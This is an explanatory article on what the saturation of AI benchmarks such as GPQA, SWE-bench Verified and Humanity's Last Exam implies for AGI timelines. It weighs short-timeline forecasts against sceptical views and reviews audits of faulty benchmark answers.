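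Proponents of this view list failed predictions to answer people who expect progress to stop at some particular ability. Aschenbrenner cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said in 2022 that even "GPT-5000" would be unable to reason about physical interactions. Aschenbrenner says GPT-4 did this easily a year later. The economist Bryan Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029. GPT-3.5 had just got a D, and GPT-4 got an A two months later. Anthropic adds that models were once unable to explain jokes or solve linguistic riddles and later became able to do both.

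I would be easy to draw too much from these cases.

Aschenbrenner lists only predictions that failed. A fair count would include all the sceptical claims made at a given date and check how many still held some years later. A failed prediction also shows only that the sceptic picked the wrong task. If even one ability barely improved despite years of direct effort by the AI companies, that would be stronger evidence against the argument than the list is for it.

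### From coding to automated AI research

Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, meaning choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI takes over the engineering, researchers can run more experiments and produce better models, which can take over more of the work. The end point is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and trains its successors unaided. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI has also published concerns about this possibility.

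Coding matters more to short timelines than science questions do. In Lifland's argument, companies automate all their coding first, possibly as early as 2026 or early 2027, and AGI follows within months or a year. He treats the time until coding is fully automated and the time from then to AGI as correlated. If full automation of coding comes early, it must have needed relatively little computing power and algorithmic progress, and the remaining steps probably need less too.

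*AI 2027* distinguishes saturating a coding benchmark from automating coding. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company can do, 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget. One of their two methods starts from the date when models saturate RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and adds the time needed to close each remaining gap. The table gives the median estimates of Lifland and of forecasters from the company FutureSearch, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

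| Gap after RE-Bench is saturated | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 42 months for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. These sums are rough, and the forecasters expected AI assistance to shorten the wait, but in this method saturation is still followed by a gap of years. The forecasts differ most on working without tests or detailed instructions. SWE-bench Verified hardly measures this, because its tasks come with a written issue and a fixed standard of success.

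A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that people are bad at listing such gaps in advance and discover new ones after closing the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from AGI, though it conceded that people had once thought solving chess would require AGI. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* roughly accepts the forecast for RE-Bench but argues that a model could saturate the benchmark and still be very far from a superhuman coder in production.

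By August 2026 the forecasters had moved further from benchmarks. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They prefer it to the time horizon because nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to full automation. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The wait is then

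5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

which leads to the spring of 2028. But the present uplift is very uncertain. With 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same formula gives about 44 months, or the spring of 2030. These forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out deliberate pauses and regulation.

People who take automated AI research seriously can still disagree widely about dates. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%.

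The case for fast progress towards AGI depends heavily on whether models can learn the judgement that research requires. Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from tasks where people set the goal. When it asked models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was, but it is still fair to compare the models with each other and with the researcher.

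The evidence on judgement is thinner. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly and asked models what to do next. Another model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research are more favourable. Halstead cites them as putting Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research judgement, on tasks whose answers can be verified.

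Anthropic argues that weak judgement would slow the process without stopping it, because most AI progress comes from incremental experiments and not from rare insights. The limit on this is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

so if coding takes half the time in AI research and becomes instantaneous, research goes only twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into this, as its engineers now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Lifland also expects diminishing returns as the easier software improvements run out, though he thinks the feedback could well be fast enough to outweigh them. If companies automated nearly all their coding and their models improved no faster than before, this link in the argument would be broken, however high the coding scores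 were.

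## The view that saturation says little about when AGI will arrive

Other researchers accept that scores rose quickly but consider this weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to change the economy over decades. They argue that benchmarks measure progress in methods, which people mistake for progress in applications, meaning products that do useful work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success at software tasks is not general intelligence. Many of these doubts rest on a distinction the AI researcher François Chollet drew in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) between being good at a task and being good at learning new ones.

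Critics often conflate four objections. Models may have seen the answers. Benchmarks may include only tasks that are easy to grade, which are also the easiest to train on. A person with a high exam score may have skills that a model with the same score lacks. Jobs may need abilities that no benchmark measures, such as learning from experience. Proof that models had seen few of the answers would remove only the first objection.

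### Exposure to the answers

Contamination is the simplest objection and the easiest to settle, because if a model scores equally well on new questions of the same kind, its score on the old ones can't have depended on memorization.

A model's score on a fixed test can also rise without the model having seen the test. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, which names GPQA and SWE-bench as examples, says that developers end up tuning their models to published tests at least indirectly. Suppose a team tries ten ways of training a model and keeps the one with the best GPQA score. No GPQA question entered the training data, so a search for copied text would find nothing, but the team has still selected for performance on GPQA. Testing the model on new GPQA questions would show how much of the winning score was luck, but not whether the model had improved at anything except questions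 like GPQA's. The article proposes a test in which a human judge designs tasks that the AI's developers don't know in advance.

### Tasks that are easy to grade

Benchmarks need to be easy to score, so they favour questions with one correct answer and bugs that a test can detect. They exclude work whose quality depends on what a client wanted, or on how a decision turns out a year later. The blog post *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that the easier a task is to measure this way, the less it tends to resemble professional work.

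The omission would matter less if models were improving just as fast at everything else. But reinforcement learning, the method behind the jump in scores at the end of 2024, needs answers that a program can check, just as benchmarks do. Tasks that suit a benchmark are therefore also easier to train on. Marcus expects the techniques behind Claude Mythos Preview to work best in coding and mathematics for this reason. If he is right, the gains on benchmarks could be entirely real and still be much faster than progress on most other work.

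Marcus also attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and scaffolds. The SWE-bench Verified record only partly supports this, because Claude Opus 5 got its top score without an elaborate scaffold, though it could run code and check the results.

Benchmark scores also lack natural units. Going from 40% to 50% on HLE may take more or less improvement than going from 50% to 60%, depending on how hard the questions are. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* therefore advises against extending the trend lines of most benchmark scores or using the scores to estimate what fraction of the way to AGI has been covered.

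People with short timelines can fairly reply that coding, though easy to grade, is also the skill that AI companies most need for building better AI. *Lab vs. Life* also mentions the suggestion that a superhuman coder may have developed general skills in planning and managing work that would help it advance quickly in other fields. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that faster coding would leave other bottlenecks in AI research. Some abilities may require data from interactions with people and the physical world, computing power costs money, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. They concede that they could be wrong and want early warning if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. How much the objection matters to a forecast therefore depends heavily on whether automated coding alone would speed up the rest of AI research.

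### Exam scores and the skills they stand for

An examiner asks a few questions and infers a much wider competence from the answers. This is usually reasonable for people, because someone who can answer a hard question about quantum states has probably spent years studying physics and learned along the way to design experiments and notice faulty equipment. A model that learned physics from text may be able to answer the same question without having learned those practical skills.

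An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, explains why the usual methods of exam design don't solve this problem. Exam designers try out candidate questions on people and keep those that separate stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The resulting exam measures human ability well, but it may not measure the same ability in a machine. GPQA's comparison of experts with skilled outsiders has the same limit, since it showed only that people need specialist training to answer the questions.

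Narayanan and Kapoor's example is the bar exam, on which GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test-takers. Narayanan notes in his lecture slides that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. He and Kapoor argue that the exam puts too much weight on subject knowledge, which language models retrieve and apply well, and too little on practical skills.

A model may also find the right answer in a way that the test's designers didn't intend. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes an image classifier that used a ruler in the photograph as a sign that a tumour was malignant, because photographs of harmless tumours were less likely to include one. This shortcut would work even on test photographs the classifier had never seen, as long as they shared the accidental pattern in its training photographs.

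Chollet argues more generally that, with enough data, developers can train a system to almost any level of skill at a given task. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. If two models both scored 90% on GPQA, one after reading a shelf of textbooks and the other after reading most of the scientific literature and practising on millions of graded problems, Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. Their scores would not show this difference, even if the questions had been kept completely secret.

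The objection is stronger against GPQA and HLE than against SWE-bench Verified, because fixing reported bugs is part of a programmer's job. The objection can also be tested. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes content validity (whether a test covers the relevant cases) from criterion validity (whether its scores agree with some other accepted measure). If models with higher GPQA scores were also more useful in a laboratory, GPQA would be a reasonable guide to that usefulness, even though laboratory work is nothing like an exam.

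Benchmark designers often have not done this checking. The linguist Emily Bender said in The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) that, in the cases she knew of, designers had not established that their benchmarks measured understanding. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a later review, found that only about half of the language-model benchmarks it examined came with a justification that they measured what they should. Without such a justification, a benchmark's scores may still predict something, but forecasters lack evidence that they predict the right thing.

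### What jobs need and tests leave out

SWE-bench Verified tests real work, but only one part of it. Each task comes with a description of the problem, and the model starts each one afresh. A programmer also has to decide which problems are worth solving, find out what users want, and learn how a particular company does things. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of this knowledge about a company is tacit, or unwritten, so models can't learn it from text.

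*AGI is not a milestone*, written when OpenAI released o3 in 2025, describes a hypothetical model with the same design as o3 but much greater competence. It could find any web page and run any code it needed, and might satisfy some definitions of AGI. But it could not learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it, and the paper predicts that it would fail badly at many real-world tasks. The three benchmarks would not reveal this inability to learn from experience, because none of them measures whether a model improves over months in the same job.

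Reliability is a separate problem. A score of 90% could mean that a model always fails the same tenth of the tasks, or that it fails any given task one time in ten. In the first case, an employer could learn which tasks to keep away from the model. In the second, somebody would have to check everything it did. Errors also accumulate over long jobs. If a job has *n* steps, each with a probability *p* of success, and a single uncorrected error ruins it, the chance of finishing is

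*pⁿ*

The chance of getting all 50 steps right is about 61% when *p* is 0.99 and about 8% when *p* is 0.95. Models that notice and correct their own mistakes will do better.

Marcus raised the same issue about METR's time horizon in May 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. That figure is based on a 50% success rate, and he noted that the results at 80% were much less impressive. Kapoor and Narayanan have co-written a paper that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

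Narayanan and Kapoor use a medical example to show why organisations adopt AI slowly when mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool appeared highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Critics have had to concede some points about long tasks. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues (2026) examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They found that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had released neither the code nor the records needed to check whether the agents had copied existing work. But they acknowledged growing evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. Because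 conventional benchmarks of such tasks would cost too much, they want independent researchers to study single long projects in detail.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect change to be slow however capable the models are. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that companies need time to build products, workers to learn to use them, and organisations and laws to adapt. On this view, even a perfect test of AGI would not show when transformative AI will arrive, because it could come decades after AGI. *AI is not normal technology* accepts their points about benchmarks, reliability and slow adoption but argues that AI might still transform human life more than any earlier technology. This disagreement is mainly about the size of the change, which could be large and still happen slowly.

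### Do critics keep moving the standard?

People impressed by the rising scores reply that critics find a new reason to dismiss each test once a model passes it. This complaint is much older than language models. Chollet quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who described how critics responded to each achievement in AI by saying it wasn't thinking. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports a similar argument from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who thinks people dismiss an ability as mechanical as soon as a machine has it.

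Chollet answers that the critics' standard was never skill at a particular task. People have to learn chess, so a strong human player has shown an ability to learn that could have been applied to something else. A chess program's skill doesn't show that ability, because it came from the programmers' intelligence. He writes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X is itself the learning of new skills across a broad range of tasks. He published this four years before GPQA existed, so he didn't invent the distinction to explain away the scores.

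The same dispute has arisen over his own test. In 2019 he introduced the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI, which are easy for people and hard to solve by memorising, and argued that they could measure a human-like form of general intelligence. By early 2025 models had largely solved the original puzzles, and defenders of the harder sequel said that even a system well short of AGI should be able to solve it. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treated that score as evidence against AGI arriving very soon. Scores on the ARC tests have since risen steeply, so that evidence is out of date.

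*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. If so, neither AI models' early failures on ARC nor their later successes are much evidence about how close AGI is. A critic who counted the failures as evidence that AGI was far off should count the successes as evidence that it is closer.

Fixing the standard in advance is one way to stop it from moving. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts the tests that psychologists use to measure human cognitive abilities and combines the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. But these tests were developed for people, so, as with exams, it is unclear what they measure in a machine. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that any definition based on benchmarks encourages companies to build systems that pass the benchmarks without being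 useful.

Some critics have named results that could count against them. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Marcus predicted that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs that an AI system can complete.

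Narayanan and Kapoor's wider thesis is harder to test, since they hold that people will be able to recognise AGI only in retrospect and that a sudden breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view. But they are also developing agent evaluations to detect when AI becomes capable enough to transform particular fields. They think crossing such a threshold is necessary for a large impact but not always sufficient. If a field changed within months of a model crossing its threshold, that would cast serious doubt on their claim that adoption takes decades.

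## The view that a score certifies only tasks of its own kind

A third view is that the scores are real but are evidence only about tasks much like those in the test. Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski discussed this view on Epoch AI's podcast in 2026. They agreed that people read too much into GPQA scores, and Adamczewski said he had done so himself. They disagreed about whether better tests would solve the problem.

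### What a high score certifies

Burnham's rule is that a model that does well on a test will do well on other tasks of the same sort, unless its developers trained it on the answers. A model that does well on GPQA can therefore be expected to solve other self-contained science problems at graduate level, even ones that call for a specialist. A self-contained task comes with everything needed to do it and a clear standard of success. Burnham thinks GPQA was never going to show how much this ability would help a working chemist, or a biologist with a chemistry problem.

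On this view, a model that resolves 97% of SWE-bench Verified can fix a bug in an established Python project from a description, well enough to pass the project's tests. HLE scores are harder to interpret this way because the organisers kept only questions that 2024 models had failed. A score of 60% therefore probably understates how well a model answers specialist questions in general.

Burnham admits that people can often safely claim a little more than this. Coding agents have proved useful for many jobs that don't look much like benchmark tasks. But he suspects that AI companies train on many more kinds of task than outsiders see. If so, the agents may still be doing tasks similar to those they were trained on.

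He advises designers to choose tasks that matter in themselves. Nobody needs a model's answer to a GPQA question, because the question's writer already knows it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of unsolved problems that mathematicians want solved, so a solution is worth having even if the model can do nothing else.

Burnham also defends tests that models saturate on the day of release. Before such a test exists, people may have only a vague feeling that models have become good at something, and the result gives them a number instead. This is a fair defence for measuring the level of ability, but a test on which models score 100% from the start can't show how fast they got there, and many timeline arguments depend on that speed.

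### The benchmark-reality gap

Adamczewski has more sympathy with those who describe a "benchmark-reality gap", the difference between a model's score on a test and its usefulness in the work the test is meant to represent. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would reach about 50% on questions like GPQA's, as models did in the first half of 2024, he would have predicted far larger effects on the economy and society than followed. He partly blames his own naivety, but he also sees a pattern in which designers try to measure some broad ability, models do well on the test, and their usefulness lags behind.

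A score of 50% was less impressive than it sounds, though. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.5

and *k* is only a third. This is a rough figure, since a model can often rule out one or two options, but a score of 50% was also well below the 70% of OpenAI's experts. What happened after models passed 90%, in late 2025, is a better test of Adamczewski's expectation. Burnham thinks the effects have been large, and points to the huge sums going into AI and to fast-growing revenue from consumers. The revenue is better evidence of present usefulness, because investors are partly betting on models that don't exist yet.

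Both men want people to keep building benchmarks. Burnham blames the gap on inflated expectations and badly chosen tasks, both of which can improve. Around 2019 he wrote a paper criticising researchers for using tests that didn't match the tasks they cared about, and he thinks the tests have become much better since. Adamczewski suspects that it may be impossible to turn long, messy work into a test, so even careful, realistic tests would keep misleading people. He gives the example of *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of professional tasks that he thinks was meant to foreshadow automation and has not done so. Burnham replies that nobody should have expected that from such self-contained tasks.

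Adamczewski also asks what counts as a similar task, and Burnham's rule is only as precise as the answer. A GPQA question with one necessary number removed would look almost the same, but the model would have to notice the omission and ask for the number, which GPQA never required.

Future tests built from messy projects could help settle the disagreement. If models saturate those tests and employers then start giving them such projects, Burnham will look right, but if employers find that the models still can't do the work, Adamczewski will look right. Economic statistics alone can't settle the question, because companies may take years to adopt a model that already works.

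### Pronoun puzzles as a marker of AGI

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Pairs like this are called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained an early example. In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed them as a test for AI. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" succeeds only half the time. People score above 90% in most studies. Levesque and his colleagues assumed that a machine would need common sense to do as well.

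*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how quickly scores on the test rose. At a competition in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58%. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%. Kocijan and colleagues, including Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to develop the challenge, concluded that a machine could solve the puzzles without reliable common sense. Models that chose the right answer often couldn't pick out the correct explanation for it.

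Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in an email to Davis in February 2011. He expected engineers to find clever tricks for this one kind of puzzle without making progress on understanding language. He wrote eight years before models solved the puzzles, so he was not changing the standard in response to their success.

Burnham recalls a list of conditions for AGI that included a high score on Winograd schemas. He may have been thinking of Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Its title said "Artificial General Intelligence" until the site later changed the wording. The question requires a single system to score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, pass a Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. It opened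 two months after a model had passed 90% on the original Winograd schemas, and Metaculus still listed it in July 2026.

Burnham and Adamczewski draw different lessons from the Winograd result. Burnham thinks it was a meaningful sign that computers were overcoming a big obstacle, their inability to handle ordinary language flexibly. He says that if progress had stopped with GPT-4, AI would still have been one of the most important technologies of the decade. Adamczewski thinks the impact would have been small if progress had stopped when models first did well on Winograd schemas. They can both be right, because GPT-4 came out more than three years after the 90% score. The score was an early sign of an ability that became valuable only after much more progress.

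The case also shows that even Burnham's narrow rule needs checking. Kocijan and colleagues cite an analysis by Elazar and others, who found that loose scoring, accidental clues and leaks from the training data had helped the models. Scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these, so part of the apparent success didn't show an ability to solve even Winograd schemas. The analysis covered only models trained on labelled examples of such tasks, so its findings may not apply to later models.

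### What chess did and did not foretell

AI researchers have called chess the "drosophila" of their field since the 1960s, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. As Ensmenger explains in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), they seem to have meant that chess was simple and familiar enough for experiments but could still teach them about more complex systems. According to the Computer History Museum, the field's founders saw human intelligence through a philosophical tradition that goes back to Aristotle. That made a game of pure reasoning a natural choice.

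IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AGI did not follow. Burnham counts chess as a failure of the lists of achievements that were supposed to signal AGI's approach. Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, who explained that chess requires "certain intellectual mechanisms and not others". A program can play superbly without being able to understand a sentence or recognize that a trophy might not fit in a suitcase. Deep Blue's win was a sign of further progress in chess, and within ten years programs on ordinary desktop computers were beating world champions.

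A victory in a game can still affect AI timelines by bringing methods and money into the field, whether or not the game is a good measure of general intelligence. Kocijan and colleagues say that the Go-playing program AlphaGo used combinations of self-play and reinforcement learning that greatly influenced AI research. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, cited by the Computer History Museum, argues that AlphaGo's 2016 win over Lee Sedol led China to spend billions of dollars on AI.

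Most people are bad at both chess and GPQA, but the models that saturated GPQA, unlike chess engines, can also write software and hold a conversation. Chess is therefore a good reason not to infer general ability from one score, but a weaker reason not to infer it from scores on many different tests.

### From a score to a timeline

People who think a score certifies only tasks of its own kind don't accept the saturation of GPQA and SWE-bench Verified as enough evidence that AI will transform the economy by 2030. They grant that the scores are real, but want separate evidence that the models can do similar tasks, that they can do whole jobs, and that employers will use them widely enough to change the economy.

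New questions of the same kind can provide the first piece of evidence. Inferring from a score that a model can do whole jobs is a bigger leap. In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Burnham cites polling in which people who used AI at work mostly used it for only part of a task. METR's study of whether software maintainers would accept patches that pass the tests also provides evidence about jobs. Burnham's favourite example is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, where nobody has simplified the work to make it gradable.

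Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, though based on paid work, are too self-contained for high scores to imply that professions will be automated. They expect saturation instead to change how people work, with workers delegating more and spending more of their time checking the results, as many programmers already do.

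The effect on a forecast depends on how the steps are related. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the three steps a 70% chance of happening by 2030, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all three is then 0.7³, or about 34%, compared with about 73% if each step has a 90% chance. The higher figures would make sense if the same general ability let models complete every step, because success at an early step would then be evidence that they could complete the next.

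### Objections from the other two views

People who expect AGI soon can object that this view treats the tests as more separate than they are. Scores on different benchmarks rise together closely enough that Epoch AI can combine them into a single Capabilities Index. Burnham leaves open whether this reflects a general ability, something like IQ in people, or AI companies' separate work on each field.

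Burnham reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI has not disclosed. Developers probably didn't train on that game, so the result is evidence of an ability shared across tasks, at least for puzzles. He is less sure that this ability extends to work that is hard to check.

The argument from automated AI research is harder to answer, because much of that research is coding. Adamczewski himself wants to know how many research tasks have a clear goal and quick feedback, like those in his MirrorCode benchmark. If most do, the coding scores would give real support to a short timeline, even when read narrowly.

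Sceptics can object, conversely, that Burnham's rule concedes too much. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, note that Google may have fitted its scaffold to the one operating system its agents built, and that it is unclear whether the scaffold would work as well on other complex software. Burnham could answer that this is a reason to test the scaffold on other projects, and that his rule would apply to whatever range of projects it could handle.

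Even such a narrow result can help a forecaster explain failures. Epoch AI argues that reasoning tests still matter because a model may fail at a practical job if it cannot reason about problems that arise along the way. If a model with high reasoning scores keeps failing, the cause is more likely to be something else, perhaps missing information or losing track of a long project.

A weakness of this view is that its defenders can respond to any disappointing result by saying that the task was of a different kind. Burnham suggests that a benchmark should have a core goal, covering the tasks it directly represents, and a stretch goal, covering what its designers hope it will predict. If the designers state both before the results come in, a failure on the core tasks will count against the view, because its defenders cannot then say that those tasks were of a different kind.

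## Are the questions and tests sound?

All three readings assume that a model's score measures how many tasks it did correctly. That holds only if the official answers are right and the tests accept every correct solution. Auditors have found faults in all three benchmarks. Their estimates of how common the faults are vary widely, partly because they examined different questions and partly because they disagreed about what counts as a fault.

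### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, reported that 29% (± 3.7 points) of HLE's official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions conflicted with published research. It used its own search agent and independent experts to compare the answers to all 321 of these questions with peer-reviewed papers (Ríos, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The papers supported about half of the answers. Whether the remaining 20% were correct depended on how one read the question.

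One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and gave oganesson as the answer. FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of oganesson, that it is probably a solid, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions it had vetted, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

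The organisers' estimates are lower than FutureHouse's. Before the release, Phan and colleagues had experts check a sample of 300 questions, removed or revised other questions with similar faults, and then checked a second sample of 300. In the end, the experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers. After FutureHouse's criticism, the organisers ran a separate review of questions in biology, chemistry and health and found about 18% disagreement. If one expert's objection is enough to count as disagreement, that figure rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result.

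Phan and colleagues argue that one reviewer's dissent should not be enough to reject an answer. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. Some questions also draw on a contributor's own experiments, so a literature search can't confirm them. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that outsiders can't check those answers. The organisers also let the original question writers reply to objections, which may have kept some doubtful answers in the test along with sound ones.

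The rule that a question had to defeat frontier models made wrong answers more common. When a contributor's answer was wrong, a model that gave the right one counted as failing, so nearly all such questions got through. Sound questions got through only if they were hard. Only about 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts passed, or 18.6%. Suppose that 5% of the submissions had wrong answers and that all of these passed. They would then make up

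0.05 / 0.186 ≈ 27%

of the questions that reached the human reviewers. The 5% is only an illustration, and contributors probably tried some questions more than once, but the calculation shows how a low error rate can become a high one. The reviewers could have caught many of these errors. However, Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors and paid more attention to accuracy, with students solving a sample of the questions from start to finish.

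*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews all 2,500 public questions. The researchers work at the Chinese company Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen model team. Experts judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately, and several AI models attempted each question eight times to help find suspicious answers. The team accepted 668 items as released. When an item looked repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections and a third group chose the final version. This produced 1,143 revised items. The team left 689 as uncertain, because the experts could not agree or because nobody available had the necessary knowledge.

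It would be a mistake to read this as saying that only 668 answers are correct. Some of the revisions changed only the explanation, which plays no part in scoring. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many changed the question or the answer. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.78 points on the text-only questions as a whole, and 29.94 points on those whose question or answer had changed. If its score on the rest stayed the same, the changed questions make up

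7.78 / 29.94 ≈ 26%

of the total. Four other models give the same share, and two more give 24% and 29%. So about a quarter of the text-only questions needed a change that could affect the score. Not all of these had wrong answers, since some had garbled notation or left out a necessary condition.

Zhai and colleagues put the average gain for eight models at 7 to 10 points. Their results table covers seven of the eight, with gains from 7.8 to 11.5. On the changed questions alone, the models' scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. Gemini 3 Pro now scores 49% on those questions, about the same as its implied 48% on the unchanged ones. The changed questions had apparently looked harder than the others mainly because they were faulty, as one would expect if their faults had got them through the organisers' filter.

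The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain. Models helped to identify suspicious answers and suggested replacements, so the new answers may lean towards what models tend to say, although experts made the final decisions. Some corrections are also debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the rate at which the second model accepts the draft when both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but the original answer describes what may happen on a real machine. Other original answers were more clearly wrong, such as one that placed the cause of a complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, in the wrong part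 of the brainstem.

The corrections also made models look less overconfident. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 points to 28. HLE had therefore overstated models' overconfidence, because it marked confident, correct answers wrong when they didn't match the official ones.

### Doubtful questions in GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond includes only questions for which the expert validators reached the official answer, a filter that tends to remove questions whose official answer is wrong. Even so, Epoch AI has estimated that 5% to 10% of the questions, or about 10 to 20 of the 198, are invalid and that the highest achievable score is about 95%, according to the benchmark directory labindex.pages.dev.

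A model can get credit on an invalid multiple-choice question. For example, if the wording leaves two options defensible, a model that knows the subject will pick the official one about half the time. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, or about 191 of 198 questions. If 10 questions are invalid, Astra must have matched the official answer on at least three of them, about as many as blind guessing would give. If 20 are invalid, it must have matched at least 13, slightly more than the 10 expected from choosing between two options at random. In either case, a model that answered every valid question correctly would score about as well as the best models do now, so their remaining errors may reflect flaws in the questions more than limits in the models.

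### Tests that reject correct repairs

A faulty test in SWE-bench Verified can do the same damage as a wrong entry in an exam's answer key. In June 2025, Brand and Denain looked for such tests among the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%. They settled on a range of 5% to 10%.

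OpenAI's audit eight months later found many more. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's reasoning model o3 attempted every task 64 times. At least six experienced engineers then reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, and another team checked any fault that an engineer reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

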